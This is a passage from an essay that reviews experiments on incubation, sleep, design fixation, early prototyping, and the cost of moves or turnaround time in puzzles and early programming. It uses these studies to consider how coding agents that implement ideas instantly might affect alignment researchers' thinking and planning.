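Slow projects also include many nights of sleep, which is a longer and more natural break. Sio, Monaghan and Ormerod (2013), in *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult*, gave people puzzles that ask for one word linking three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". People then returned to the puzzles they had failed, either after sleeping, after a similar period awake, or straight away. Those who had slept solved more of the difficult puzzles than the other two groups, and there was no difference on the easy ones. Their advantage over the people who stayed awake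 suggests that sleep helps in a way that time alone does not. But these puzzles depend on remote associations between words, which spreading activity in memory could plausibly find, and even the difficult ones have one-word answers, so the result may not extend to research problems.

### Ideas in the working lives of physicists and writers

*When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) reports two diary studies of creative ideas in real work. The first followed 45 physicists, most with doctorates, and 53 professional writers, many of them screenwriters. Every night for two weeks, participants described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one, and answered questions about what they had been doing and thinking when it came. Six months later, they received their descriptions and rated the ideas again. The second study repeated this with 27 physicists and 60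 writers for one week, with a follow-up after three months.

Gable and colleagues counted an idea as a product of mind wandering only if the person was doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea. By this definition, 19.9% of the ideas in the first study and 19.2% in the second came during mind wandering. People rated these ideas as neither more nor less creative or important than their other ideas, both on the same night and months later. But they were more likely to concern a problem the person had been stuck on. In the first study, 26.2% of ideas about stalled problems came during mind wandering, compared with 13.9% of ideas about problems that were going steadily. In the second, the figures were 19.7% and 9.2%.

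One in five is too high an estimate for physicists, whose work is probably closer to alignment research than screenwriting is. Physicists were doing something unrelated to work when they had 18.8% of their ideas in the first study and 12.3% in the second, so the share that came during mind wandering can't have been higher than that. Writers had about a third of their ideas away from work, which raised the average. Physicists had most of their ideas, 60% in one study and 66% in the other, while they were actively pursuing the project.

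The diary can't show that mind wandering caused any of these ideas. People spend much of their waking life away from work, so some ideas will occur to them then anyway, and an hour of work may well produce more ideas than an hour of washing up. Participants rated their own ideas, and the diary doesn't show which ones they would have had without the time away.

When an idea came with a feeling of sudden insight, people rated its importance higher that night than that of other ideas, by about 1 point out of 7 in the first study and 0.7 in the second. Over the following months, the ratings of these ideas fell by about 0.75 points more than those of other ideas in both studies, which removed most or all of the advantage. This result has received less attention than the headline figure but may matter more for fast implementation. Some fall is likely whenever people first rate an idea at its most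 exciting moment, but a researcher who decides at that moment whether to pursue it faces the same problem.

With a coding agent, that researcher can start building the same evening, when confidence in the idea is highest. Waiting a few weeks would let the excitement fade before anyone had spent much effort on the idea. A quick test might correct the overrating sooner, provided it tested the idea well. Either would help, but this has little to do with incubation, because the researcher can benefit from the delay without solving anything during it.

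### Waiting for an agent

No experiment has used waiting for a coding agent as the break, so applying these findings to agents requires inference. A researcher who spent three weeks coding an experiment had not set the problem aside in the psychologists' sense, because writing code is demanding work on a closely related task and often forces decisions about the research question itself. If those weeks improved the research, conscious thought during the coding may have contributed more than incubation did. The physicists' diaries are consistent with this explanation, since most of their ideas came while they were working on the project. An agent that does the coding would then remove some of the occasions for thinking, even if it left the researcher with plenty of free time.

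However, the three weeks of the slow version included about twenty nights of sleep, several weekends and many hours spent on other things, none of which occur when an experiment goes from idea to result in an afternoon. The experiments on breaks and sleep suggest that some of this time away was useful, especially when the researcher was stuck on something difficult. They do not suggest that three weeks were necessary, and a break of a few minutes or a single night might provide much of the benefit.

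A researcher who goes home while an agent runs gets a break from work. One who starts four agents on different projects spends the wait reading plans, checking output and answering questions. Whether that helps depends on how incubation works. If a break helps by drawing attention away from a wrong approach, switching projects may be enough. If it helps through rest, switching probably won't be enough. If it helps through unconscious associations, supervising agents looks like a poor choice, because it uses much the same verbal and technical thinking as the original problem.

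Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis implies that a wait full of demanding supervision would bring a smaller benefit, while Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis implies that the demands would make little difference. The diaries mildly support the more hopeful view. Physicists had about a fifth of their ideas while working on another problem or project at work, more than they had while doing something unrelated to work. Supervising an agent on one project might likewise supply a useful cue for another. But the physicists were doing the other work themselves, and an hour spent approving an agent's requests may offer fewer cues than an hour of calculation.

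The benefit of a break may also depend on the work done before it. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks help more after longer preparation, and Poincaré believed that the unconscious mind combined only those ideas that earlier conscious work had set in motion. A researcher who hands a question to an agent within a minute of thinking of it has done very little preparation, so even a restful wait may produce less than it would have after a morning of work on the problem. In the experiments with immediate breaks, however, people who had only read the problem gained more than those who had worked on it first. Their task was to think of uses for household objects, which everyone already knows a lot about. Preparation is likely to matter more in a field where the researcher doesn't yet know which ideas are relevant.

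## Experiments on early prototypes and attachment to first ideas

In the incubation experiments, people either took a break or kept thinking. A researcher with a coding agent can instead build a first version straight away. Design researchers have studied early building for decades, mostly by giving students small physical problems such as protecting an egg from a fall. Some found that building makes people stick to their first idea, while others found that it helps them move past it. These findings seem to differ largely because the studies varied in how much effort the building took and what people could learn from the result.

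### Copying a flawed example

Research on fixation in design began with Jansson and Smith (1991), who asked people to sketch designs for everyday objects, including a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Half first saw a picture of an existing solution, and the other half received only the problem. The pictured solutions contained deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the instructions. People who had seen a picture repeated its features, including the faults, far more often than the others did. According to *Idea fixation in design*, the participants were senior mechanical engineering students and, in one experiment, professional engineers. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* also reports that the effect appeared on four problems and among experienced designers.

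Experimenters measure fixation by counting how often an example's features appear in designs by people who saw it, then comparing that rate with the rate among people who didn't. They need the comparison because some features are obvious enough that people would include them anyway. Suppose an example rack has four features, and a participant who saw it draws five racks. The features could appear 20 times in total, and they appear 12 times, or 60%. If they appear 25% of the time in designs by people who never saw the example, the estimated effect of seeing it is 35 percentage points.

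This score counts repetition whether or not people notice it, so it may include features they copied deliberately because they work. The flawed examples partly avoid this problem, since nobody has a good reason to copy a fault. Jansson and Smith also found that people kept repeating particular faults after a warning to avoid them, but Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) eliminated the effect with such an instruction. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave 12 teams of master's students three of the 1991 problems. Teams that had first learned about fixation repeated fewer features of the examples. If the teaching had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time (p = 0.025).

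Following an example can sometimes help. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but the ideas were more novel, and those that copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality. These benefits were larger when the examples were fewer and less common. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between familiar ones. These are average effects, however, and individual studies disagree. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments that follow a similar plan, describes great variety in their methods and results.

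A coding agent's first version of an idea could serve as such an example, and whether it helped would then depend on how unusual it was. Anthropic's agents proposed a narrow range of methods for reducing sycophancy, which gives some reason to expect that first versions from agents would be ordinary.

### Wire, plastic and sunk cost

The worry about instant implementation is mainly that people will become attached to a first version of their own idea, rather than to an example from somebody else. *Design and other types of fixation* (1996) describes design teachers' complaint that students commit to one solution too early, and adds that practitioners can find it hard to leave an idea they have developed.

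One explanation for this attachment is the sunk cost effect, in which people stick to a course of action because of money or effort they have already put into it and cannot recover. If so, people should cling more to prototypes that took longer to build.

Viswanathan (2012), in *Cognitive Effects of Physical Models in Engineering Idea Generation*, tested this with 110 students at Texas A&M University. The students had to think of as many objects as they could that would hold ten sheets of paper together without damaging them. During the main part of the session, some students only sketched their ideas. Others also built them as they went, either by bending steel wire or by a much slower method, softening plastic pellets in hot water and shaping them in a mould. Reviewers sorted the ideas into groups of similar designs. An idea counted as novel if few others resembled it, and a student's variety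 score was the share of all the groups that their ideas covered.

The plastic models were less novel and less varied than the wire models, which were about as novel as the models from students who had only sketched. So the slowness of building, rather than building itself, apparently narrowed people's ideas.

The results for the sketches were less clear. When reviewers scored every sketch, including designs that nobody could build, both groups of builders scored lower on novelty than the students who only sketched. The sketchers drew more designs that relied on principles such as magnetism or electricity, which were novel but impossible with the materials available. Whether the builders' lower novelty is a loss depends on the work. Someone who needs a paper clip can ignore the impossible designs, but in research an idea that nobody can test yet may be the one worth keeping.

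The experiment supports the sunk cost explanation but doesn't separate sunk cost from other possible causes. Plastic and wire differed in more than building time, since many students had to make their plastic clips much larger than normal. Students who finished fewer models would also have covered fewer groups, no matter how willing they were to abandon the earlier ones.

Viswanathan uses sunk cost to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Kiriyama and Yamamoto observed designers at work and reported that building reduced the variety of their ideas. Christensen and Schunn also saw builders become fixated. Both studies involved complicated problems that took a lot of effort. In an experiment by Youmans (2011), by contrast, people who built their designs copied fewer features from an example than people who did not. Similarly, when Viswanathan gave students a flawed example of a toy stunt car,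 they copied its faulty use of LEGO blocks in their first designs but partly corrected this in their final ones. These results are compatible because building can free people from someone else's faulty idea by exposing its faults, even though a laborious build makes them more attached to their own idea.

The dissertation recommends quick, cheap models. It also suggests that one person could come up with the ideas and another could build them, so that the person with the ideas never puts in the effort that creates the attachment. Using a coding agent comes close to this arrangement. But the experiments did not test this division of work, and people may cling to an idea simply because it is theirs.

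In an earlier paper-clip experiment from the same dissertation, students who built and tested their ideas in wire produced a much higher share of working designs than students who only sketched. When they then sketched more ideas without building them, their share of working designs fell to about the level of those who had only ever sketched. Building had helped them correct individual designs, but it apparently had not taught them to predict how wire behaves. This was a single session, and Viswanathan notes that people revise such expectations slowly. Still, a researcher who relies on an agent to find out what works could likewise get better results without understanding the problem any better.

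### Feedback and alternatives

In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (2009), Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer gave 28 students 25 minutes to design a container that would protect a raw egg from a fall, then 15 minutes to build a final version from fresh materials. One group had a full carton of eggs and encouragement to test repeatedly. The other had a single egg, which they needed for the final drop, so they could not test. On average, the egg survived a fall of 6.1 feet in containers built by the students who tested, and 3.3 feet in those built by the others. If the groups were equal in size, this difference corresponds to an effect of about d = 0.9, though an estimate from 28 people is very imprecise.

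The experiment compares testing with no testing, so it can't show that testing early is better than testing late. It suggests that feedback helps people more when they can interpret it. Among the twelve students who had done an egg-drop exercise before, those who could test reached 8.7 feet, while those who couldn't test reached 3.8 feet. For newcomers, the figures were 4.3 and 2.8. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, but it fits the concern that fast results help an experienced researcher more than a student.

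One student's first container held the egg in a square wooden frame, and the egg broke at one foot. The student added a platform and a parachute but kept the frame, and the later versions also failed from low heights. Dow and colleagues point out that the frame could easily jab into the egg and crack it. The student never drew that conclusion from the tests, although he wondered in the final interview about using something softer. The tests showed immediately and clearly that the designs had failed, but they did not show why.

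Testing also did not lead people to consider more designs. Most picked a direction at the start and refined it, and one said of a platform with cushioning, "I don't see any other way". Keeping to one core idea was not always a mistake, since the student whom Dow and colleagues credit with the best overall design had done so from the beginning.

Dow and other colleagues tested a remedy in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010). Novice designers made advertisements for a website. Some received a critique after each prototype, while others made several before receiving any critique. Those who worked on several at once produced more diverse advertisements, and their final ads attracted more clicks and better ratings from experts.

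This complicates the advice from the models of product testing. In those models, testing one design at a time helps because each result can guide the next attempt. The models leave out that an early result can also hold the designer's attention on the design that produced it. With a coding agent, a researcher can get five versions for little more effort than one, and so could compare them before committing to any. The benefit would depend on the five being really different.

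Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) compared prototyping with planning in software development, which is closer to computational research than the egg experiment is. Seven teams developed the same small program, four starting with a specification and three with a prototype. The prototyping teams' programs performed about as well, took 45% less effort and 40% less code, and were easier to learn and use. However, they scored somewhat lower on functionality and robustness, and the specification teams produced more coherent designs. With only seven teams, the skill of a few programmers could explain much of the difference. If the pattern is real, it is a reason for caution about prototyping first in research, where a coherent design matters more than ease of use.

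### Deciding when to stop exploring

In most of these experiments, the experimenters set the timetable, but in real work somebody has to decide when to stop exploring and commit to one idea. Kagan, Leider and Lovejoy studied this decision in *Ideation-Execution Transition in Product Development*, with 118 people at the University of Michigan. Each had 20 minutes to build a structure from playing cards and paper clips that would hold as many coins as possible, as high as possible. In the first phase, they could experiment with plenty of cards and clips. In the second, they received exactly ten of each and had to build the final structure. They earned the value of the coins times the structure's height in inches, divided by three, so $2 in coins at nine inches earned $6.

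The experimenters told three groups to switch to the final materials after 5, 10 or 15 minutes. People in the fourth group decided for themselves when to switch.

| Time of the switch | Failed to present a valid structure | Mean earnings | Mean earnings of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 4% | $5.17 | $5.39 |
| After 10 minutes | 13% | $6.28 | $7.24 |
| After 15 minutes | 23% | $5.38 | $6.95 |
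| Own choice | 33% | $3.39 | $5.08 |

People who chose their own schedule earned much less than the three groups with imposed schedules, who averaged $5.64 overall. The differences in mean earnings among those three groups were small enough to be chance. Longer exploration seemed riskier, with more failures but better structures from those who succeeded. That risk might be worth taking in a research field that benefits mainly from its few best results, but perhaps not for a student who needs one finished project.

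Those who chose for themselves switched after 10.7 minutes on average, close to the halfway point. But they were slower to start building and testing, first trying to place coins on a structure after 8 minutes and 18 seconds, compared with 5 minutes and 38 seconds for the others. Kagan and colleagues estimate that this delay accounts for about a third of the difference in earnings. The number of ideas people tried did not explain the difference in earnings. The instructions may have contributed to the delay, because they told people to ask for the final materials once they felt certain about the structure they wanted to submit.

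A second experiment gave another 95 people the same task. All of them could choose when to switch, but under one of three conditions:

- Some received advice to build and test early. They earned $5.53 on average.
- Some had to name a switching time before they started, and then keep to it. They earned $6.07.
- Some could switch only after showing a structure worth at least $1. They earned $6.67.

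All three groups did better than the people who had chosen freely, but only the advantage of the required structure was statistically clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. So there is only weak evidence that advice to build early is enough on its own, even though people who received it tested their first structure more than two minutes sooner.

Requiring people to show a working structure did not make them build any earlier, but it improved their ideas. Kagan and colleagues scored each type of design by the average earnings of everyone who submitted it. Among people who tried more than one idea, those who had to show a working structure improved by $3.85 from their first idea to their second. For those who had chosen freely, the second idea was slightly worse than the first. The requirement seems to have made people judge their approach and replace it if it was poor. They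 still failed more often than people whom the experimenters had told to switch after 5 or 10 minutes.

These results count against a simple rule of waiting before building, and also against relying on one's own sense of being ready. It is less clear how far they apply to research, because Kagan and colleagues limit their conclusions to projects with a hard deadline, an objective measure of performance and changes that become more expensive later on. Alignment research often has no objective measure of performance. Late changes are also less of a problem with coding agents, because rewriting an experiment now takes much less work. Committing too early then does less damage, provided the researcher is willing to reverse the decision.

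A required prototype can also narrow people's ideas. *Analysing influences on design space exploration* (Yamashita, Zorn and colleagues, 2025) followed eight master's students, in two teams, as they designed a Bluetooth speaker over a semester. The students knew they would have to build a full-scale paper model at the end. Both teams chose fairly simple designs that they could build, and every tracked feature of the initial designs was still there twelve weeks later. The study had no comparison group, and the students received grades for their models, so this is only suggestive. The timing of the requirement may explain the contrast with the coin experiment, where people had to show that a rough version worked before they committed to it. The students chose an idea in a 90-minute workshop and then had to deliver it.

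### When the problem is not given

The people in these experiments were all given a problem. Researchers must also decide what the problem is, and the best-known study of that decision is about art. In *The Creative Vision* (1976), Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi asked 31 art students to choose from 27 objects, arrange them and make a drawing. Some students settled quickly on what to draw. Others handled more objects, examined them more closely and were still changing the drawing's basic structure late in the session. Expert judges rated these students' drawings as more original. In follow-ups about seven and eighteen years later, they also tended to be more successful as artists, although the relationship was modest.

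This supports keeping a question open for longer, but it is a correlation in a small group, and more talented artists may explore more anyway. The students who settled late spent the time handling the objects and drawing, so the result is not evidence for waiting. A researcher who has an agent try several versions of a question, and changes the question after seeing each result, may be working much like them. One who asks for a complete set of results on the first version is more like the students who settled early.

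### What designers say about their own fixation

Most of the experiments lasted an hour or a few hours, while professional projects can last months or years. Nathan Crilly of the University of Cambridge interviewed thirteen professional designers for *Fixation and creativity in concept development* (2015). According to the university's summary, *Researchers study concept of design fixation* (2015), the designers blamed fixation on commitment to initial ideas, constraints that prevented exploration, and workplaces where people own their ideas and so have a reason to defend them. "You always think your idea's good," one said, and then "you push other ideas to the side". They thought that working in diverse teams and making and testing models helped to prevent fixation.

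Experience could reduce fixation or make it worse. Designers who remembered past failures tended to keep to solutions they knew would work, while those who had worked on varied projects remembered that a problem usually has several solutions. In the interviews, the most effective protection was reflecting on earlier episodes of fixation. If the same is true of research taste, instant implementation could help by letting a young researcher work on many different projects in a year, but only if they also took time to reflect on where they had gone wrong. However, this evidence comes from the recollections of thirteen people, who could describe only the episodes they had recognised.

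Success can also cause fixation. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* traces the development of a hand saw, an electrical plug and a bicycle wheel, and concludes that a creative block can be difficult to overcome because it results from an earlier breakthrough. To get past such a block, the designer may have to give up something that works. An early positive result from an agent could block a research project in the same way, especially if the result is good enough to publish.

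Colleagues may recognise the problem before the designer does. *Uncovering early indicators of fixation* (2019) identifies four responses that suggest someone is fixated on a concept: applying "band-aids", insisting that the concept already covers the point, calling the question irrelevant, and declaring a change impossible. Coding agents make band-aids particularly tempting. If a colleague objects that an experiment does not rule out another explanation, the researcher can have the agent add a control condition within minutes, and may never ask whether the experiment was the right one.

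### Conditions that favour early building

Early building is most likely to help when it takes little effort, when people can see from the result what is wrong, and when they have several alternatives to compare. Coding agents clearly reduce the effort. Judging by the experiments with wire and plastic models, researchers should find it easier to drop an experiment that took an afternoon than one that took a term. They could still become attached to it later, once they have paid for a large computing run, drafted a paper and told colleagues what to expect.

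Agents do less to improve the quality of feedback. A broken egg is easy to see, but one student still misread why it broke. An alignment experiment can appear to succeed for a reason unrelated to its hypothesis, as when a lie detector responds to a statement's wording rather than its truth. Such an early result would make the researcher more confident in a mistaken idea, and several similar versions might share the flaw.

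When people commit also matters. In the coin experiments, they tended to do better when someone had set that time in advance or when they had to show something that worked before committing. With an agent, nobody has to agree to weeks of coding, so an afternoon's test can grow into a project without anyone deciding that it should.

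## Experiments that changed the cost or delay of each attempt

A researcher who can test an idea in an afternoon has less reason to think it through beforehand. Psychologists have tested whether people plan less when acting is easy by varying how much effort or time each move in a puzzle takes. Computer scientists debated a similar question in the 1960s, when new systems began to return programmers' results at once instead of hours later. These experiments are the closest tests of the claim that instant implementation reduces planning, and some also measured whether planning more improved the work.

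### A typed command instead of a single key

The 8-puzzle is a square frame of nine spaces that holds eight numbered tiles. The player slides tiles into the empty space, one at a time, until they match a target arrangement. Beginners tend to choose the move that immediately makes the tiles look most like the target. This often causes problems, because a tile in the right place may have to move out to let another one past. Looking several moves ahead helps, but it takes mental effort, and a player can avoid that effort by sliding tiles and seeing what happens.

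Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne (1998) had some people move a tile in a puzzle by pressing one key, while others had to type a string of characters. According to Chambers's *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (2006), the people who typed solved the puzzle in fewer moves. They also paused longer between moves and voiced more plans when they thought aloud.

By the end of testing, the people who typed needed less time per puzzle as well as fewer moves. The time matters more, because someone who can move a tile with one key loses very little by making twice as many moves. The people who typed also kept their advantage when they switched to the easier version. They had apparently learned a better way of solving the puzzle. The case for slow thinking depends on lasting benefits like this one, although it appeared only on puzzles of the same type.

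An earlier study by Svendsen (1991) used the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move disks one at a time between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People who typed commands mastered the puzzle in fewer attempts than people who used a mouse. Typing differs from using a mouse in more than effort, so O'Hara and Payne gave everyone a keyboard and changed only how laborious each move was. People with the more laborious version again used fewer moves.

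In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) then tested other obstacles. One experiment slowed only the undoing of moves in the slide-jump puzzle, in which counters change places by sliding into a gap or jumping over each other. Another made people wait before their next move in the 8-puzzle. Both changes led to more planning and shorter solutions.

The result on undoing suggests a drawback to agents that can quickly rewrite an experiment. Committing to a poor design does less damage, but if people plan less carefully when they can easily take a move back, they will probably also commit to poor designs more often.

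### Why a few seconds can change a strategy

The most detailed explanation of these results is the theory of "soft constraints", which the psychologists Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu put forward in 2004. A hard constraint determines what a person can do. For example, if a program shows a file only after a click, the user has to click. A soft constraint makes one possible strategy slightly quicker than the others, so people are more likely to choose it. According to the theory, people settle on whatever mixture of looking, moving and remembering saves time over the next few moments, often without deliberating. Differences of a third of a second to three seconds are enough to change the mixture.

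In 2000, Fu and Gray had people copy a pattern of coloured blocks. When people had to wait one second to see the pattern, they looked at it less often and copied more blocks from memory after each look. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006) point out in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* that people did this even though they made more errors.

If the theory also holds for research, planning could decline without anyone deciding to stop thinking. Asking the agent to run something would usually be quicker than working out what the result ought to be, so the researcher would drift towards asking. But the theory concerns choices people make within seconds, and people presumably deliberate more before spending a week on an experiment.

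In *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011) applied the theory to planning. They asked 36 psychology students to slide ten coloured blocks around a four-by-four grid until they matched a goal pattern. A third of the students could see the goal all the time. Another third had to move the mouse over it to reveal it, and the rest had to do that and wait 2.5 seconds. With the delay, students made an average of 9.5 moves for each look at the goal, compared with 1.1 when it was always visible. They also spent longer thinking before their first move, but they needed as many moves to solve the problem.

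A second experiment, with another 36 students, used eight blocks on a three-by-three grid, which demands more planning. The delay again led people to think longer before they started and again made no clear difference to the number of moves. The students thought aloud, and Waldron and colleagues analysed recordings of six people from each group. Those who could always see the goal voiced 0.2 plans per problem before acting and 3.1 while moving blocks, compared with 2.4 and 0.8 for those with the delay.

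The total number of plans was therefore about the same, 3.3 without the delay and 3.2 with it. With the delay, though, plans made up a larger share of what people said (18% against 13%). In this small sample, the delay mainly changed when people planned. A researcher who starts an experiment without much thought may likewise plan later, while looking at the first results.

### The same delay with a better result

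Morgan and Patrick (2013), in *Paying the price works*, used the same three conditions with the Tower of Hanoi, and here the extra planning did improve performance. They gave 36 students a series of four-disk problems that each took at least 15 moves to solve. Students who had to wait to see the goal needed about 18 moves on average and solved half of the problems perfectly, while those who could always see it needed almost 23 moves. The effect on the number of moves was very large (about d = 1.6), but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only 12 people.

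| | Goal always visible | Goal visible under the mouse | Mouse and a 2.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten blocks (Waldron and colleagues)** | | | |
| Seconds before the first move, excluding the cost of access | 5.4 | 10.9 | 12.9 |
| Moves to solve | 41.9 | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Seconds to solve, including the cost of access | 64.0 | 63.7 | 85.1 |
| **Tower of Hanoi (Morgan and Patrick)** | | | |
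| Seconds before the first move, excluding the cost of access | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Moves to solve | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Seconds to solve, including the cost of access | 53.3 | 55.7 | 49.5 |
| Problems solved perfectly | 13% | 22% | 50% |

The people with the delay did not take longer to solve the Tower of Hanoi, even counting the time they spent waiting. They were also the only group whose share of perfect solutions clearly rose with practice. The people who planned more seem to have discovered an efficient method for the puzzle, which is to work first on getting the largest misplaced disk to its destination.

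Morgan and Patrick suggest why the same delay had not helped with the blocks. The ten-block problem had many easy routes to the goal, so planning helped little. In the eight-block problem, remembering the goal pattern may have left people too little mental capacity for planning. The positions of four disks are much easier to remember. If this is right, a delay helps people most when there is a better method to find and they can keep enough of the problem in mind to find it. That might be true of choosing the right control condition for an experiment, but not of predicting how a large AI model will behave in a new situation.

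In another experiment with 54 students, Morgan and Patrick interrupted some of the problems for ten seconds with a blank screen, mental arithmetic or a smaller version of the puzzle. After these interruptions, students with the delay finished in fewer moves than those who could always see the goal. They also resumed without looking at the goal again more often than students who only had to move the mouse to see it. Someone who supervises several coding agents switches between projects all day, so planning each project properly at the start might be especially useful to them.

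### Slower actions and slower information

Slowness can also make people's work worse. In a 2006 experiment, Waldron and colleagues gave the ten-block problem to 72 students and separately varied whether they had to type a command for each move and whether they had to wait to see the goal. Typing commands reduced the average number of moves from 44.6 to 35.8. It also made students less likely to declare a problem finished when it wasn't, although they took longer over each problem. Waiting to see the goal raised the average number of moves from 38.0 to 42.4 and roughly tripled those errors.

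Before coding agents, running an experiment took weeks of work, and so could finding out how somebody else's code worked or what an earlier experiment had shown. Agents speed up both. The puzzle results suggest that researchers may lose something when experiments become effortless to run, but they give no reason to think the same about finding information faster.

### Planning that people choose and planning they are made to do

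Chambers tested whether people who face laborious moves look further ahead or just choose the next move more carefully. In the most direct test, students solving the 8-puzzle had to enter at least three moves at a time, which did not improve their performance and may have made it worse. In later experiments, people could decide when to plan further ahead, and a scoreboard rewarded them for doing so. They used fewer moves and took no longer overall. These results suggest that requiring researchers to write a plan before every run might achieve little, but giving them a reason to plan could help.

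In the later experiments, people came to plan about 11 moves at a time when they solved the 8-puzzle repeatedly from the same starting position, but only about four when each puzzle had a new starting position. Research questions are rarely the same twice, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to research.

Even voluntary planning does not always improve performance. Chambers reviews studies of the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi in which the disks are all the same size. In one by Gilhooly and colleagues, people averaging 21 years old planned about six moves ahead, while people averaging 67 planned about four and made more mistakes in their plans. But on most of the later problems, the older group needed no more moves than the younger one. The position of the disks after each move gave them enough clues to make up for a weak plan. In a Tower of Hanoi study by Davies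 (2003), planning beforehand helped with a 15-move problem but not with a 31-move one, though people had only 15 seconds to plan.

These studies suggest that skipping the planning does little harm when each result reliably shows what to do next. This is often true of debugging, where an error message identifies the line that failed, but often not of alignment experiments, which can appear to succeed for the wrong reason.

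People may also get used to a delay. Chambers made the computer respond more slowly while people solved water-jar problems, in which they pour water between jars of different sizes to reach a target amount. People with the delay performed better than those without it, but they adapted to it, and the benefit was smaller than in the experiments that rewarded planning. But Waldron and colleagues found that practice made little difference to how the delay affected planning, and in the Tower of Hanoi experiment the benefit grew with practice. All of these experiments were short, so they cannot show what people do after months of waiting for results.

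### The dispute over time-sharing

In the early 1960s, most programmers used batch processing. They handed in a program, an operator ran it with other people's, and they collected the results hours later. The delay between submitting a program and seeing its results is called turnaround time. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once through their own terminals, and each got an almost immediate response. Time-sharing systems cost more to run, but supporters argued that they paid for themselves by saving programmers' time.

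Critics replied that programmers would become lazy and careless if they could run anything immediately. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported that people had argued about this at conferences and in print with almost no experimental evidence. The only related studies they named were from 1967, one by Gold and one by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig.

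Smith (1967), in *A comparison of batch processing and instant turnaround*, studied students on an introductory programming course. Some got their results within a few minutes, and others waited a few hours. The evidence favoured the faster system. But students earned bonus points for solving a problem in fewer than a set number of runs, which gave everyone a reason to think before each run. Without the bonus, students using the faster system might have behaved differently.

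Sackman and colleagues ran their experiment at the System Development Corporation, an American software company, with 12 programmers who averaged seven years' experience. Each had to debug two programs, one that solved algebraic equations and one that found the only path through a 400-cell maze. They debugged one program at a terminal. For the other, they gave written instructions to a member of staff and got the results two hours later, which simulated batch processing. Two hours was considerably shorter than the usual wait, but most of the programmers still complained.

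Programmers debugged between 50% and 300% faster at the terminal, depending on the program. The slower method used about 30% less computer time, though this difference could easily have been due to chance. Sackman and colleagues suggested that programmers at a terminal may have deliberately used more trial and error, using more computer time to save their own. But nine trainees in a second experiment used less computer time when they could interact freely with the computer, perhaps because they didn't have to keep reminding themselves where they had got to.

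The main result is less impressive than it looks, because the debugging hours included programmers' waiting time. A method with a two-hour delay was therefore likely to take longer even if it made people think better. Differences between individuals were also far larger than the difference between the two methods. On the algebra program, the slowest programmer took 170 hours and the fastest took 6.

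The computer scientist Butler Lampson criticized an earlier report of the same experiment in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*. Lampson's main objection was that the experiment had not really tested instant interaction. After changing one line, the user had to wait for the computer to translate the whole program again, which could take 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal. Lampson wrote that the same change would take about 10 seconds on a better system. The sample was also too small to give reliable figures. Lampson dismissed the report's graph of how debugging time might depend on turnaround time, because the experiment had not varied the delay and the graph assumed a straight line.

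Lampson's first objection also limits what the experiment can show about coding agents. The experiment compared a wait of hours with a clumsy system that often made people wait for minutes, so it provides little evidence about the effect of cutting minutes to seconds. But Lampson did not defend slow computing. By the experiment's figures, the programmers' debugging time had cost more than twice as much as the computer time, and Lampson thought it made sense to leave the "dirty work" to the machine.

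### Open problems and larger samples

Researchers who want to know what an experiment shows are only partly like programmers who want to get a program working. *Time-sharing and batch-processing* (Gold, 1969) reports a trial at MIT that was closer to the researchers' situation, in which people used a computer to help them make decisions and solve problems. Time-sharing and batch processing cost the same overall, but people performed much better with time-sharing, which gave them results sooner. They would probably have spent significantly less if they had stopped once they matched the batch users' performance. This is good evidence against the idea that quick results generally make people think worse.

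*Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) reports the largest trial. In an introductory course at the US Air Force Academy, 415 cadets solved 12 standard problems using either time-sharing or batch processing, with the same computer and programming language. Cadets using batch processing needed fewer runs, but the elapsed time was the same for both methods. Batch processing was easier for beginners working on well-defined problems, while time-sharing was easier for more skilled users working on open-ended ones. The cadets preferred time-sharing.

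Experienced alignment researchers mostly work on open-ended problems, so this result suggests they have more to gain from speed than to lose. It is harder to apply to students in the field, because they are beginners who often work on open-ended problems, and the trial's summary doesn't cover that combination.

### A five-minute pause after each result

The trial most relevant to research, one of the smallest, tested Gold's 1967 suggestion that people might think more about their overall strategy if they could not use the computer for a while after each result. *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology* (Boehm, 1970) describes the trial, which took place at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, had two hours to decide where to put three emergency hospitals on a map and when ambulances should use the motorways. They aimed to minimise the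 average response time. After the computer evaluated a plan, they could revise it and try again.

One group could use the computer whenever they liked. After each result, other groups had to wait five minutes, eight minutes, or a varying time that averaged five minutes before using it again. The last group could use it freely but had instructions to use it as little as possible.

The people with a five-minute pause found the best solutions on average, and they used less computer time and less of their own time than the people with free access. If the pauses had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Eight minutes was too long, and *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971) reports that it was especially disruptive for experienced users. Less experienced people with the five-minute or variable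 pause generally did better than their experience would have predicted.

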